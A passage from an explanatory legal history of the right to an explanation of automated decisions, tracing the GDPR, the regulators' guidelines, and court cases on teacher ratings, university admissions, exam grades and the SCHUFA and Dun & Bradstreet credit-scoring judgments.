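Edwards and Veale therefore preferred other parts of the GDPR: the rights to erase data and to move them elsewhere, the duty to build privacy into systems from the start, certification schemes, and impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's risks before using it. These would spare individuals some of the work, but they are poor substitutes in cases like the loan applicant's. An impact assessment might improve the scoring model for everyone, yet she might still not learn that her file records a missed payment that never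 happened. Their objection is a convincing case against relying on explanations alone, and they themselves accepted that individual rights can be useful.

Their follow-up also covered French administrative law, which required public bodies to give the kind of explanation that scholars were trying to find in the GDPR. Under rules that took effect in 2017, a French public body that uses an algorithm to reach an individual decision must tell the person, on request, which parameters it used and, where appropriate, how it weighted them in their case. The rules also apply to decisions in which the algorithm played only a part.

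### What the regulators decided

The Article 29 Working Party, through which the EU's national data protection authorities issued joint advice, published a draft of its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in October 2017 and adopted the final text on 6 February 2018. The guidelines, which lawyers usually cite as WP251, do not bind courts, but they showed companies what regulators would expect when the GDPR began to apply that May.

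The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, not merely a right to object, partly because of the exception for explicit consent. That exception would make little sense in a right to object, since nobody can consent to a decision and object to it at the same time. Wachter and colleagues had called both readings possible and recommended the prohibition.

The authorities also said that token human involvement was not enough to escape Article 22, a loophole Wachter and colleagues had feared. According to the Working Party, a decision remains solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's results "without any actual influence on the result". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Controllers should also record in their impact assessments how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

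This test depends on what the reviewer does, so signing a refusal isn't enough. It is still difficult for an outsider to apply, because the applicant receives the same letter whether or not the reviewer examined the file. A loan officer who agrees with the software in 98 cases out of 100 may be accepting its output without checking it, or she may be examining each file and finding that the software is usually right.

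The Working Party asked controllers to explain the logic involved by finding simple ways to describe "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". Controllers don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but the information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. They can't use complexity or trade secrets as an excuse for giving no information.

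The guidelines are less consistent about whether people can learn the reasons for a decision about them. On the right of access, the authorities largely sided with Wachter and colleagues. They wrote that Article 15(1)(h) concerns the envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and that the controller should provide general information about the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". A few paragraphs later, when discussing the safeguards, they wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis", which is close to Mendoza and Bygrave's argument. The authorities did not explain how a person could get that understanding from aggregate information.

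Their example of a loan refusal doesn't resolve this. The lender lists the main characteristics it considered, such as the details on the application form, previous payment arrears and public records of insolvency. It explains where each came from, why it is relevant and how the applicant can have the decision reconsidered. This is more than most lenders' privacy notices contained, but it resembles the letter of general factors that the applicant with 470 points could have received before she applied. With aggregate weights, she would also learn that payment history counts for more than income across all applicants, but not how much her own two missed payments had lowered her score.

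### What was left for the courts

A month after the GDPR began to apply, the two camps still disagreed. SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling* (2018), an article from a British society for technology lawyers, sided with those who saw a right to explanation. It also argued that everyone had overlooked the duty of accountability, which requires a controller to be able to show that it complies with the GDPR. A lender that cannot say why its software refuses people would have trouble showing this, whether or not an applicant asks for an explanation.

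Only the Court of Justice could decide whether the right of access extends to an individual decision. It would also have to confirm or reject the regulators' view that Article 22 is a prohibition. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) still treated that question as open.

Trade secrets were another problem. The Working Party had said that companies could not use them as an excuse to refuse all information, but Recital 63 protects them. Neither text specifies who should weigh a company's secrets against a person's need to understand a decision.

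The guidelines also assumed that a lender relying on a credit agency's score could explain it. In practice, the agency may keep its formula secret, which leaves the lender unable to explain the score. The agency, in turn, can reply that it did not make the loan decision. If both are right, the applicant cannot get an explanation from either. One of the first questions about Article 22 to reach the Court of Justice was whether the agency's score could itself count as the decision.

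## 2017 to 2024: examination grades, university places and teachers

Teachers and students were challenging automated decisions about jobs, grades and university places while scholars argued about the GDPR. Several won, although they relied mostly on laws other than the GDPR, some of them much older.

### Secret performance scores in Houston

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District in Texas began rating its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and used the result to sort teachers into five bands. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over three school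 years, between 20% and 25% of them left the district annually.

In 2014 several teachers and their union sued under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment forbids a state to take a person's property without due process, and property can include a job under contract. The teachers wanted the formulas and data needed to check their scores. SAS kept its formulas secret even from the district, which had never checked a score itself.

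Case law covering Texas requires a school to tell a teacher why it is dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to show errors in their scores. The district had given them a general account of the method, instructions for reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. But an expert witness with far better access to the code than any teacher could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that mistakes could happen and would not be promptly corrected, because a new calculation would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

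Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough and that the controllers should have been able to run their own tests.

By this standard, an explanation has to let the person check the result. The loan applicant could check hers with the lender's formula, because her score of 470 depended only on her own file. A Houston teacher's score also depended on the results of students across the state, so she would have needed their data too. Smith thought the right remedy was to overturn the district's policy and let SAS keep its secrets.

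Smith only refused to decide the due process claim in the district's favour without a trial. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher who had given evidence in the case, overstated the ruling by describing it as a finding that the district had violated the teachers' rights.

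The district settled in October 2017, before trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the American Federation of Teachers, in *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. It had ended its contract with SAS the year before, so the settlement mainly stops it from using such scores this way again.

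### Italian teachers and the "knowable" rule

A 2015 law launched a mass recruitment of Italian schoolteachers and set the rules for assigning them to posts. The education ministry had to go down the ranking and place each teacher according to her stated preferences, and it used software to do this. Some teachers from the Bari area asked for upper secondary schools but were sent to lower secondary schools in distant provinces, to teach subjects they had never taught. In the next round, a few weeks later, colleagues ranked below them got permanent posts near home.

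Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), ruled for the teachers in *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019). It encouraged automation for large, repetitive procedures with fixed criteria, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematics and subject to the ordinary principles of public administration. The rule must be "knowable" (*conoscibile*), meaning that people must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, how it produces decisions, what it gives priority to and which data it uses. The authority must also state the legal rule behind the formula in terms that citizens and judges can understand.

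The judges found some of the results illogical and apparently contrary to the 2015 law. They also held that being unable to understand how the software had assigned the posts was enough by itself to invalidate the procedure. This ruling goes further than the GDPR's information duties, since a lender's failure to explain a refusal does not overturn the refusal. The Italian teachers kept the more suitable posts that the ministry had found for them after an interim order in 2017.

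The second judgment, *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), concerned transfers in 2016 that had sent teachers far from home although there were vacancies in the provinces they had chosen. The ministry argued that the algorithm only put its directives into mathematical form, so anyone who knew the directives knew the logic. The court answered that the ministry had to demonstrate that the software followed the law, and had merely assumed it. A general description of the system, which is all that Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR required, would have been of little use to these teachers, because it would have stated that the software respected their preferences, which they disputed.

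The court also rejected an argument based on the software makers' confidentiality. It reasoned that companies supplying tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with that power. Smith had let SAS keep its secrets on the condition that its scores no longer be used, an option the Italian court did not give the companies.

Only the second judgment drew on the GDPR, from which it took three principles: people have a right to know about automated decisions and to understand their logic, a human being must be able to check and overrule the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The court based the third on Recital 71 without discussing the limited legal force of recitals. It also observed that the right of access lets people ask for information after a decision, but did not say whether the answer must explain that particular decision. Its demand for human control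 is hard to reconcile with its praise for software that leads directly to a final decision. The ministry lost, however, because it had not met a public authority's ordinary duty to justify its actions.

### France: self-learning systems and Parcoursup

In 2018 the French parliament adapted the country's data protection law to the GDPR. The new law requires a public authority that automates decisions about individuals to be able to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. An amendment with almost the same wording, proposed in the lower house (the Assemblée nationale), was meant to prevent authorities from making automatic decisions with algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, such as deep learning.

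The Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which reviews French statutes, interpreted the law in the same way in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). It ruled out administrative decisions based solely on a self-learning system that the authority cannot explain. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told American lenders much the same. A French authority can still let such a system advise an official, because the ban covers only decisions based on the system alone.

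The Council considered algorithms again two years later in a case about Parcoursup, the national platform for applying to French universities and colleges. When a university course has more applicants than places, a committee assesses the applicants by criteria it sets itself and may use an algorithm to help. The statute exempted these algorithms from France's general disclosure rules to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. Only applicants whom a university had refused could ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for the decision.

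UNEF, a students' union, asked the University of La Réunion for its algorithms and their source code. The university did not reply, which the law treats as a refusal, and the union lost in the local administrative court. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then referred the statute to the Constitutional Council in *CE 15 janv. 2020, req. n° 433296* (2020).

Article 15 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 gives society the right to call public officials to account. In *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, the Council held that this includes a right of access to administrative documents. It accepted the secrecy of deliberations as a reason to limit that right, but found it disproportionate to withhold all information about the criteria from outsiders once the year's admissions were over. Each institution must therefore publish the criteria it used and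 state how far it relied on algorithms.

Both sides claimed victory the same day. *Parcoursup* (2020), by the union UNEF, announced the end of opacity and said that the algorithms would have to become public. The higher education ministry's press release, *Parcoursup : Le Conseil constitutionnel confirme la constitutionnalité du dispositif Parcoursup* (2020), welcomed a decision that upheld the system. The statute did survive. The union had won publication of the criteria, but not of the source code it had requested from La Réunion.

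Publication is now routine. A decree of February 2021 made it compulsory to publish the reports on the platform, and more than 11,000 appear each year, according to a defence of the system published by the Assemblée nationale. They come too late to help that year's applicants, but later applicants and researchers can use them to compare courses, which is impossible with a single refusal letter.

A refused applicant can also ask how the university ranked and weighted its criteria, even though, as the Council pointed out, universities may not base their decisions on an algorithm alone. Under the GDPR, she might have had no right to information about the algorithm's logic, because a committee was involved in the decision. People in France still dispute how much such committees contribute in practice. Affelnet, the French system that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools, has also drawn complaints.

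### England's A-level grades in 2020

The government cancelled England's 2020 A-levels, the school-leaving exams that university places depend on, because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent the exam boards a grade for each student in each subject, along with a ranking of the students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, found the teachers' grades too generous, as they would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual therefore had the boards adjust the grades with a statistical model before students received them in August. Ofqual (2020) described the model in a privacy statement for the public.

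The model first predicted how many students at a school would get each grade in a subject. It started from the school's results in that subject, normally from 2017 to 2019, and adjusted them if that year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the predicted grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

Suppose a school had 20 chemistry students and the model predicted two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The teachers had given five students an A. The student they ranked fourth would get a B, because the two As went to the students ranked first and second. A truthful counterfactual explanation would be that she would have got an A if her teachers had ranked her second, or if earlier students at her school had done better, which she could not have influenced.

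Past results are a poor guide for very small groups, so for these groups the model relied wholly or partly on the teachers' grades. According to Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the full statistical adjustment applied at 71% of the schools and colleges offering mathematics but only 2% of those offering German. A student in a small class was therefore more likely to keep a teacher's optimistic grade.

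The model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% were within one grade of what the teachers had submitted, but a student can lose her university place over a single grade.

Britain had left the EU, but the GDPR still applied there until the end of 2020. Ofqual argued in its privacy statement that the grades fell outside Article 22 because people were involved before and after the model ran. Teachers supplied estimated grades and a ranking of students, and the model never altered the ranking. Exam board officers then checked the results and could refuse to approve them.

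The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, repeated Ofqual's position that no automated decision-making took place and advised students to complain to the exam boards first, according to a statement quoted in Computer Weekly. A blog post, *A-levels and data protection* (2020), pointed out that Ofqual's statement acknowledged "automated elements" in the process. The post also questioned the ICO's advice, since the GDPR obliges the ICO to handle complaints and does not require people to go elsewhere first. *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-level controversy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the grading decision appeared to come entirely from an algorithm.

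The student ranked fourth in chemistry had probably received a solely automated decision under the regulators' test of human involvement, which is whether a person can influence the result. Ofqual had a reasonable point that the teachers' ranking was a real human judgement and decided who got the better grades within a school, but the teachers made it before the model ran and could not change the grades it produced. Exam board officers could influence the grades, but they mainly checked whole subjects and unusual cases, and nobody routinely reviewed a particular student's grade.

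No court ruled on Ofqual's reading of Article 22. ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges* reported that lawyers backed by the campaign group Foxglove were preparing a challenge based on the GDPR, equality law, irrationality and the limits of Ofqual's statutory objectives. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government reversed its policy. In *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, it admitted to "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Ofqual's *Changes to awarding GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA summer 2020* (2020) confirmed that students would receive the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. In *Big data and algorithms lessons from class of 2020* (2020), the law firm Blake Morgan noted that many commentators had disputed Ofqual's reading of Article 22 and regretted that the courts would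 not consider it.

These students had more information than almost anyone else who has faced an automated decision. Ofqual published the plain-language account and a technical report of more than 300 pages. But under the original arrangements, schools could appeal if they thought the boards had applied the model incorrectly, which did not help a student who got a B because the model had been applied correctly. This is a clear example of what Edwards and Veale had warned against in 2017, mistaking information for a remedy.

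### The International Baccalaureate and exam monitoring

A month earlier, the International Baccalaureate (IB), whose school diploma students take in many countries, had also replaced its cancelled exams with a model based partly on schools' past results. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IB insisted the model was not an algorithm and declined to publish it. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research received letters from many graduates and their parents, and wrote to the IB to ask how the grading differed from a normal year.

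Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. The Nanovic Institute's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* describes students' complaints to the country's data protection authority about profiling, unfairness, a lack of transparency and inaccurate data. In August 2020 the journalist Asher-Schapiro reported that the authority, in a draft decision, planned to order the International Baccalaureate (IB) to issue new grades without using "school context" or "historical data". The authority considered both unrelated to a student's own achievements.

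The draft relied on the duties of fairness and accuracy, which apply to all processing of personal data. The authority therefore did not need to show that the grades were solely automated, and so avoided the argument about human involvement that dominated the English dispute. Students also did not need to obtain the formula and work out how much their school's record had lowered their grades.

The IB had until 21 August to respond. It then adjusted its results and promised that no student's grade would fall, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). The draft was a non-binding advance notice, so it is evidence of how one regulator read the GDPR but not a precedent.

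Regulators have also examined software that watches students while they take exams at home. Denmark's data protection authority examined the IT University of Copenhagen's use of one such program, ProctorExam, in spring 2020 and found it lawful, the university reports in *The Danish Data Protection Agency*. The case was about whether the university could monitor students, not whether it had to explain a decision to them. Explanation would become an issue if a university penalised a student because the software had flagged her behaviour. The EU's AI Act now classes systems for grading, admissions and exam monitoring as high-risk.

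### Why public law did more than the GDPR

This is partly because the GDPR never applied in Texas and did not yet apply when the Italian ministry's software assigned teachers in 2015 and 2016. It could have decided only the disputes over Parcoursup, the A-levels and the IB.

The GDPR was a poor fit for what some of the claimants wanted. The right of access belongs to the person whose data a controller processes, so a students' union could not use it to demand a university's algorithm. The Declaration of 1789 gave the union a claim on behalf of the public. The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions were also limited to those based "solely" on automated processing. Public authorities generally have to justify their decisions whether an official or a computer made them, so neither the Italian teachers nor the French applicants had to show that no human had been involved.

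The GDPR leaves much of this to national law, because a statute that authorises automated decisions must supply its own safeguards. An Italian article on algorithmic recruitment, *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico e il ruolo del responsabile*, gives transparency a special role among those safeguards and adds that access to the source code alone does not achieve it. The protection such a safeguard offers therefore depends on the country's administrative law and on whether its courts will annul a decision that the authority cannot explain.

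Public law, however, mostly binds public bodies. The IB is a private organisation, and when Norwegian students complained about it, their education ministry could do little more than write a letter. The data protection authority could threaten to order new grades only because of the GDPR. Like those students, the loan applicant is dealing with a private organisation, so she can't ask an administrative court to annul her lender's refusal.

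## 2021 to 2023: when a credit score counts as a decision

A German woman who had been refused a loan got an administrative court to hear her dispute by suing the regulator that had declined to help her. She is known as OQ in the Court of Justice's judgment (C-634/21), which is printed in full after Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. The lender had turned her down after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to delete entries that she said were wrong.

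SCHUFA told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It withheld the items it had counted and their weights, citing trade secrecy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted that argument for SCHUFA's formula in 2014. SCHUFA also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. Other agencies took the same position, according to JD Supra.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which in October 2021 asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's score could itself be a solely automated decision.

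The Wiesbaden judges wanted to close the gap that the regulators' guidelines had left. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to disclose the logic involved in its score, and the lender could not disclose it because it would not know it.

### How the Court applied Article 22

The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023. The case was its first chance to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The judgment divides Article 22(1) into three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect.

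The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, partly because under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It found that the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness counts as a decision. Automation was not in dispute, since the Wiesbaden court had already described the score as automated in its question.

To decide whether the score had a significant effect, the Court looked at what lenders do with it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low, so the Court concluded that the score itself significantly affects the person. An agency therefore takes a solely automated decision when it produces a score automatically and a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

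The Court considered only whether a human was involved in producing the score. The score is still automated if a bank employee signs the refusal, and her work matters only as evidence of how far the bank relies on the score. Noguera writes that companies had believed a human final step kept them outside Article 22. For scores bought from an agency, the judgment restores much of what the GDPR's negotiators gave up when they dropped "or predominantly" from the European Parliament's draft.

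The law is less clear when a lender calculates the score itself and a loan officer then reviews it. The Court read Article 22 broadly because companies might otherwise evade it when three parties are involved. That argument is weaker for a lender with its own formula, which cannot say that someone else holds the explanation. An applicant might therefore have a stronger claim against an outside agency than against a lender that uses the same formula in-house.

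The Court also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it, not only a right to object. Unless one of the exceptions applies, SCHUFA therefore may not produce scores that lenders rely on strongly. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), described scoring as "permitted only under certain conditions".

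### What the Advocate General would have SCHUFA disclose

The judgment did not specify what SCHUFA should have told OQ. Nine months earlier, Advocate General Pikamäe (2023) had argued in *Conclusions de l'avocat général* that the right of access in principle includes the method of calculation. In his view, an agency could withhold the algorithm as a trade secret, but it could not refuse all information. He also thought that the duty to provide intelligible information ruled out any obligation to disclose the algorithm, because a complicated formula would be of doubtful use without an explanation.

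According to the English version of the Court's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023), the agency should explain its method in sufficient detail and give "the reasons for a certain result". The release then says that the agency should generally provide the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". This is inconsistent, because aggregate weights do not explain an individual result. The regulators' 2018 guidelines had the same inconsistency.

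datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, found Pikamäe's standard unclear. It thought that an agency could probably meet it without naming every factor, by indicating which factors or groups of factors carry more weight. The Court of Justice did not rule on the content of the explanation until 2025.

### Is the agency responsible for what lenders do?

The same website criticised Pikamäe's main argument, and most of its objections apply equally to the judgment. An agency does not control whether a bank's employees look at anything besides the score, and often does not know. Yet this determines whether the agency has duties it can be fined for breaching. The same score could therefore count as a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank but not when it sends it to another.

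Pikamäe partly answered this objection by arguing that the agency should be responsible for producing the score, not for how others use it, because the score is the source of any harm and many lenders may rely on it. An agency can also ask its clients what they do with its scores, and it could remove much of the uncertainty about its disclosure duties by explaining every score to anyone who asks. But part of the objection remains, because the agency would still not know whether Article 22 prohibited it from producing a particular score.

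datenrecht.ch also denied that there was a gap. A bank that takes an automated decision has to explain it, and the GDPR does not excuse a bank that lacks the information. The threat of a fine would lead banks to demand the logic from the agency in their contracts. The Court replied only that the lender "generally does not have it", which does not show that the lender could not get it.

A better reply is that the contractual solution works only when the bank's own refusal is solely automated. If a loan officer makes the final decision with real discretion but usually follows the score, the bank may owe no information about the logic and so have no reason to ask the agency for it. The website was right, however, that there was no gap in the rights to correct and delete data, because OQ could demand both from SCHUFA whether or not the score was a decision.

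Its last objection was that the ruling might leave people worse off, because someone who contests the score with the agency can at most obtain a better score, not the loan she wants. The judgment does not force her to choose between contesting the score and contesting the bank's refusal, because it leaves open whether the refusal is a second automated decision. An Austrian complainant represented by the privacy group noyb pursued both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. His complaint is the subject of a decision by the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde's *Bescheid* (2025).

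But the objection is sound where a loan officer has genuinely reviewed the file. If an agency removed the false missed payment in the earlier example and raised the applicant's score to 510, Article 22 would not require the lender to reconsider her application, even after it learned of the correction.

### How much reliance is "strong"?

The Court gave no percentage, only the Wiesbaden court's phrase "almost all cases". The English phrase "draws strongly" is weaker than the German judgment's *maßgeblich* and the *de manière déterminante* of Pikamäe's French text, which are closer to "decisively". German was the language of the case, and even the English judgment refers at one point to the score's "determining role". The score therefore probably has to settle the matter in most cases, not just carry a lot of weight.

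Pikamäe would have set a stricter test than the Court, requiring that the bank's rules and practices generally leave it no discretion in applying the score and that it rely on scores in this way consistently. The Court's answer does not mention consistent practice.

A lender may also rely heavily on a bad score but less on a good one. According to the Wiesbaden findings that Pikamäe quotes, a bad score almost always leads a bank to refuse a consumer's application, while someone with a good score may still be refused because she has no collateral. In the example, the applicant with 470 points would meet the test, but someone with 520 points whom a loan officer turned down over collateral would not.

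The Higher Regional Court of Munich (OLG München) doubted those findings in *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025), noting that German law requires lenders to consider income, assets and other circumstances as well as the score. The requirement is weak evidence of what banks do, because a bank can check the income of everyone who reaches the score threshold and still refuse everyone below it.

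The court had a better argument about cause. SCHUFA also tells banks about recorded payment defaults, and a serious default may be enough for a refusal whatever the score, so a high refusal rate among people with low scores would not prove that the score was decisive. But if the bank's software rejects everyone with a default, the bank itself has made a solely automated decision, which it can easily explain.

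The Munich judges also considered online shopping, where a customer with a bad score usually only has to pay in advance. They did not regard that as a significant effect.

### Who has to prove it?

The man who brought the Munich case had listed kinds of contract that he said he had been unable to get because of SCHUFA's scores, and three banks that had received bad scores. The judges held that he had to prove that a particular bank had refused him because of a score, and he had not done so. They explained that the Court of Justice had not examined how far banks rely on scores, because the Wiesbaden court had assumed strong reliance in its question. They suggested that he could have called the bank employee who handled his application as a witness.

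This was a notice that the court intended to dismiss his appeal, not a final ruling, but Munich judges took the same view in later cases. Another panel of the court did so in July 2025, in OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025*. In September, in *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), the panel that had issued the first notice considered the case of a man who did produce three refusals. It agreed with the lower court that he had not proved why he had been refused.

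That requirement is nearly circular. People ask for the logic involved because they do not know why a lender refused them, but in Munich they have to prove the reason before they are entitled to that information.

A lower court in Bavaria found a way around the problem on 29 April 2025. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, a woman had applied to many banks for consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000. They had all refused, some without explanation and some citing her SCHUFA score. The judge went through the list of enquiries with her and accepted that 19 had ended in a refusal.

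She had to show that each refusal had happened, but not what had caused it. Because SCHUFA's clients pay for its scores, the court presumed that the clients rely strongly on them unless SCHUFA proves otherwise. It added that small lending is largely automated, and that it would be highly unusual for a bank to review a small-loan application individually after receiving a bad score.

The second reason is more convincing than the first. A bank may pay for a score because it finds it useful, even if the score does not decide the outcome. The woman's own bank had also refused to lend to her, although SCHUFA had sent it no score in reply to an enquiry in July 2023. Still, a presumption is fairer than the Munich rule because SCHUFA can ask its clients how they reached their decisions. SCHUFA had offered the court no evidence of how they did so. It relied on a contract term forbidding clients to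 process the score further by automated means, which does not show whether clients complied.

LG Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to pay the woman €3,000 in damages and to state, for each score, which data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. Under an order like that, the applicant in the example would learn that she would have scored 510 without the false missed payment. The court rejected many of the woman's other claims and ordered her to pay three quarters of the legal costs.

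At a hearing on 18 June 2026, judges at the Federal Court of Justice indicated that they would probably overturn a Dresden ruling that had given people broad rights to information from SCHUFA (ad-hocnews, 2026). Their preliminary view was that calculating a score is not necessarily an automated decision. This is consistent with the 2023 judgment, which also required strong reliance on the score. The court set its ruling for 21 October.

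### The search for a legal basis

A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception covers it. LG Bayreuth ruled out the contract exception because the woman had no contract with SCHUFA. The exception may be wider, since the GDPR refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which could mean the bank. Nobody had argued that the consent exception applied.

That left national law as a possible basis for scoring. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires, among other things, that scores rest on a scientifically recognised method and not solely on a person's address. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was a valid basis, because the section regulates the use of scores but not their production. Pikamäe concluded that the section was incompatible with the GDPR, but the Court of Justice left the question to the Wiesbaden court. OLG München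 found Pikamäe's reasoning unconvincing and reasoned that if producing a score can count as a decision, it can also count as using the score.

The Court of Justice held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the safeguards in Article 22(3), which are the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Section 31 provides none of these, which is a more serious defect than its wording. LG Bayreuth declined to apply the section and found that SCHUFA offered no procedure with these safeguards for the calculation of scores, although people could dispute individual entries in their files. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) says people have all three rights when a score is decisive.

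The German government proposed to replace the provision with a new section 37a, which would have authorised scoring under stricter conditions. The Bundestag did not vote on it before its term ended in 2025, as LG Bayreuth noted.

### Scores for hiring and fraud

The Court's reasoning does not depend on the score being about credit. Noguera expects it to affect health, insurance, housing and employment. Austria's highest administrative court said in VwGH (2026) that profiling of any kind is itself an automated decision if its result largely determines what a third party does and the person is significantly affected. The company that had appealed in that case asked whether a person must point to a particular decision, or whether it is enough that the profiling might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one.

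If a company scores job applicants and an employer interviews only those above a certain mark, the employer relies on a low score at least as strongly as OQ's bank did. A fraud score could also count as a decision if a bank closes a customer's account because of it, but probably not if a shop only asks for payment in advance.

Whom a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation also depends on the vendor's role. The question from Wiesbaden concerned one controller passing a score to another, and SCHUFA is a controller because it decides for itself what to collect and how to score it. A hiring vendor that scores applicants only on an employer's instructions is usually a processor, the GDPR's term for a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. The right of access does not apply to processors, so the applicant has to ask the employer. The GDPR requires the processor to help the employer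 answer. datenrecht.ch thought banks and credit agencies could make roughly the same arrangement for themselves.

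## 2024 to 2026: what the Court of Justice says an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by an agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union calls her CK in its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22).

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had already sent her, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score, and that the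 agency should at least have given proper reasons for withholding more.

That ruling became final, but the agency sent CK nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application because it thought the agency had already done enough. She then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The judges had to enforce an order to provide "meaningful information" but did not know what information the agency had to give her.

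They appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency should disclose (paragraph 24): the personal data it had turned into factors, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. An interval might be an age band, such as 30 to 39, in which everyone gets the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's (paragraph 25). With that list she could test whether the agency had accurately described the rule it used.

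The judges had reason to want such a test, because the score that the agency gave CK showed a very good credit standing, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. In February 2022 they asked the Court of Justice what the information must contain, whether CK must be able to verify it, and what should happen when a company claims secrecy. The Court suspended the case until it had decided the SCHUFA case on credit scores, and resumed it in February 2024.

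### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court began by comparing the word "meaningful" across language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant and the Spanish one significant, while the English and German words can refer both to the value of the information and to how easy it is to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary (paragraphs 40 and 41), so information that is accurate but useless to the reader is not enough. For "logic", it drew on the Czech and Polish versions, which use words for "procedure" and "principles" (paragraph 42).

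The Court argued mainly from the purpose of an explanation, which is to give people the reasons they need to contest a decision (paragraphs 55 and 56). Mendoza and Bygrave made a similar argument in 2017. In paragraph 57 the Court also cited Recital 71 and recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. It wrote that, according to the recital, the person "must" have this right, but the recital's word is "should". The argument from purpose is strong enough without this support from the recital.

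Wachter and colleagues had relied on the fact that the right of access and the duties to give advance notice share the same wording. The Court noted the shared wording and held that the right and the duties form a whole (paragraph 46), but it did not explain how the same words can require more after a decision than before it. The most likely answer is that the controller must provide "all relevant information" (paragraph 43), and the reasons for a decision become relevant once it has been made.

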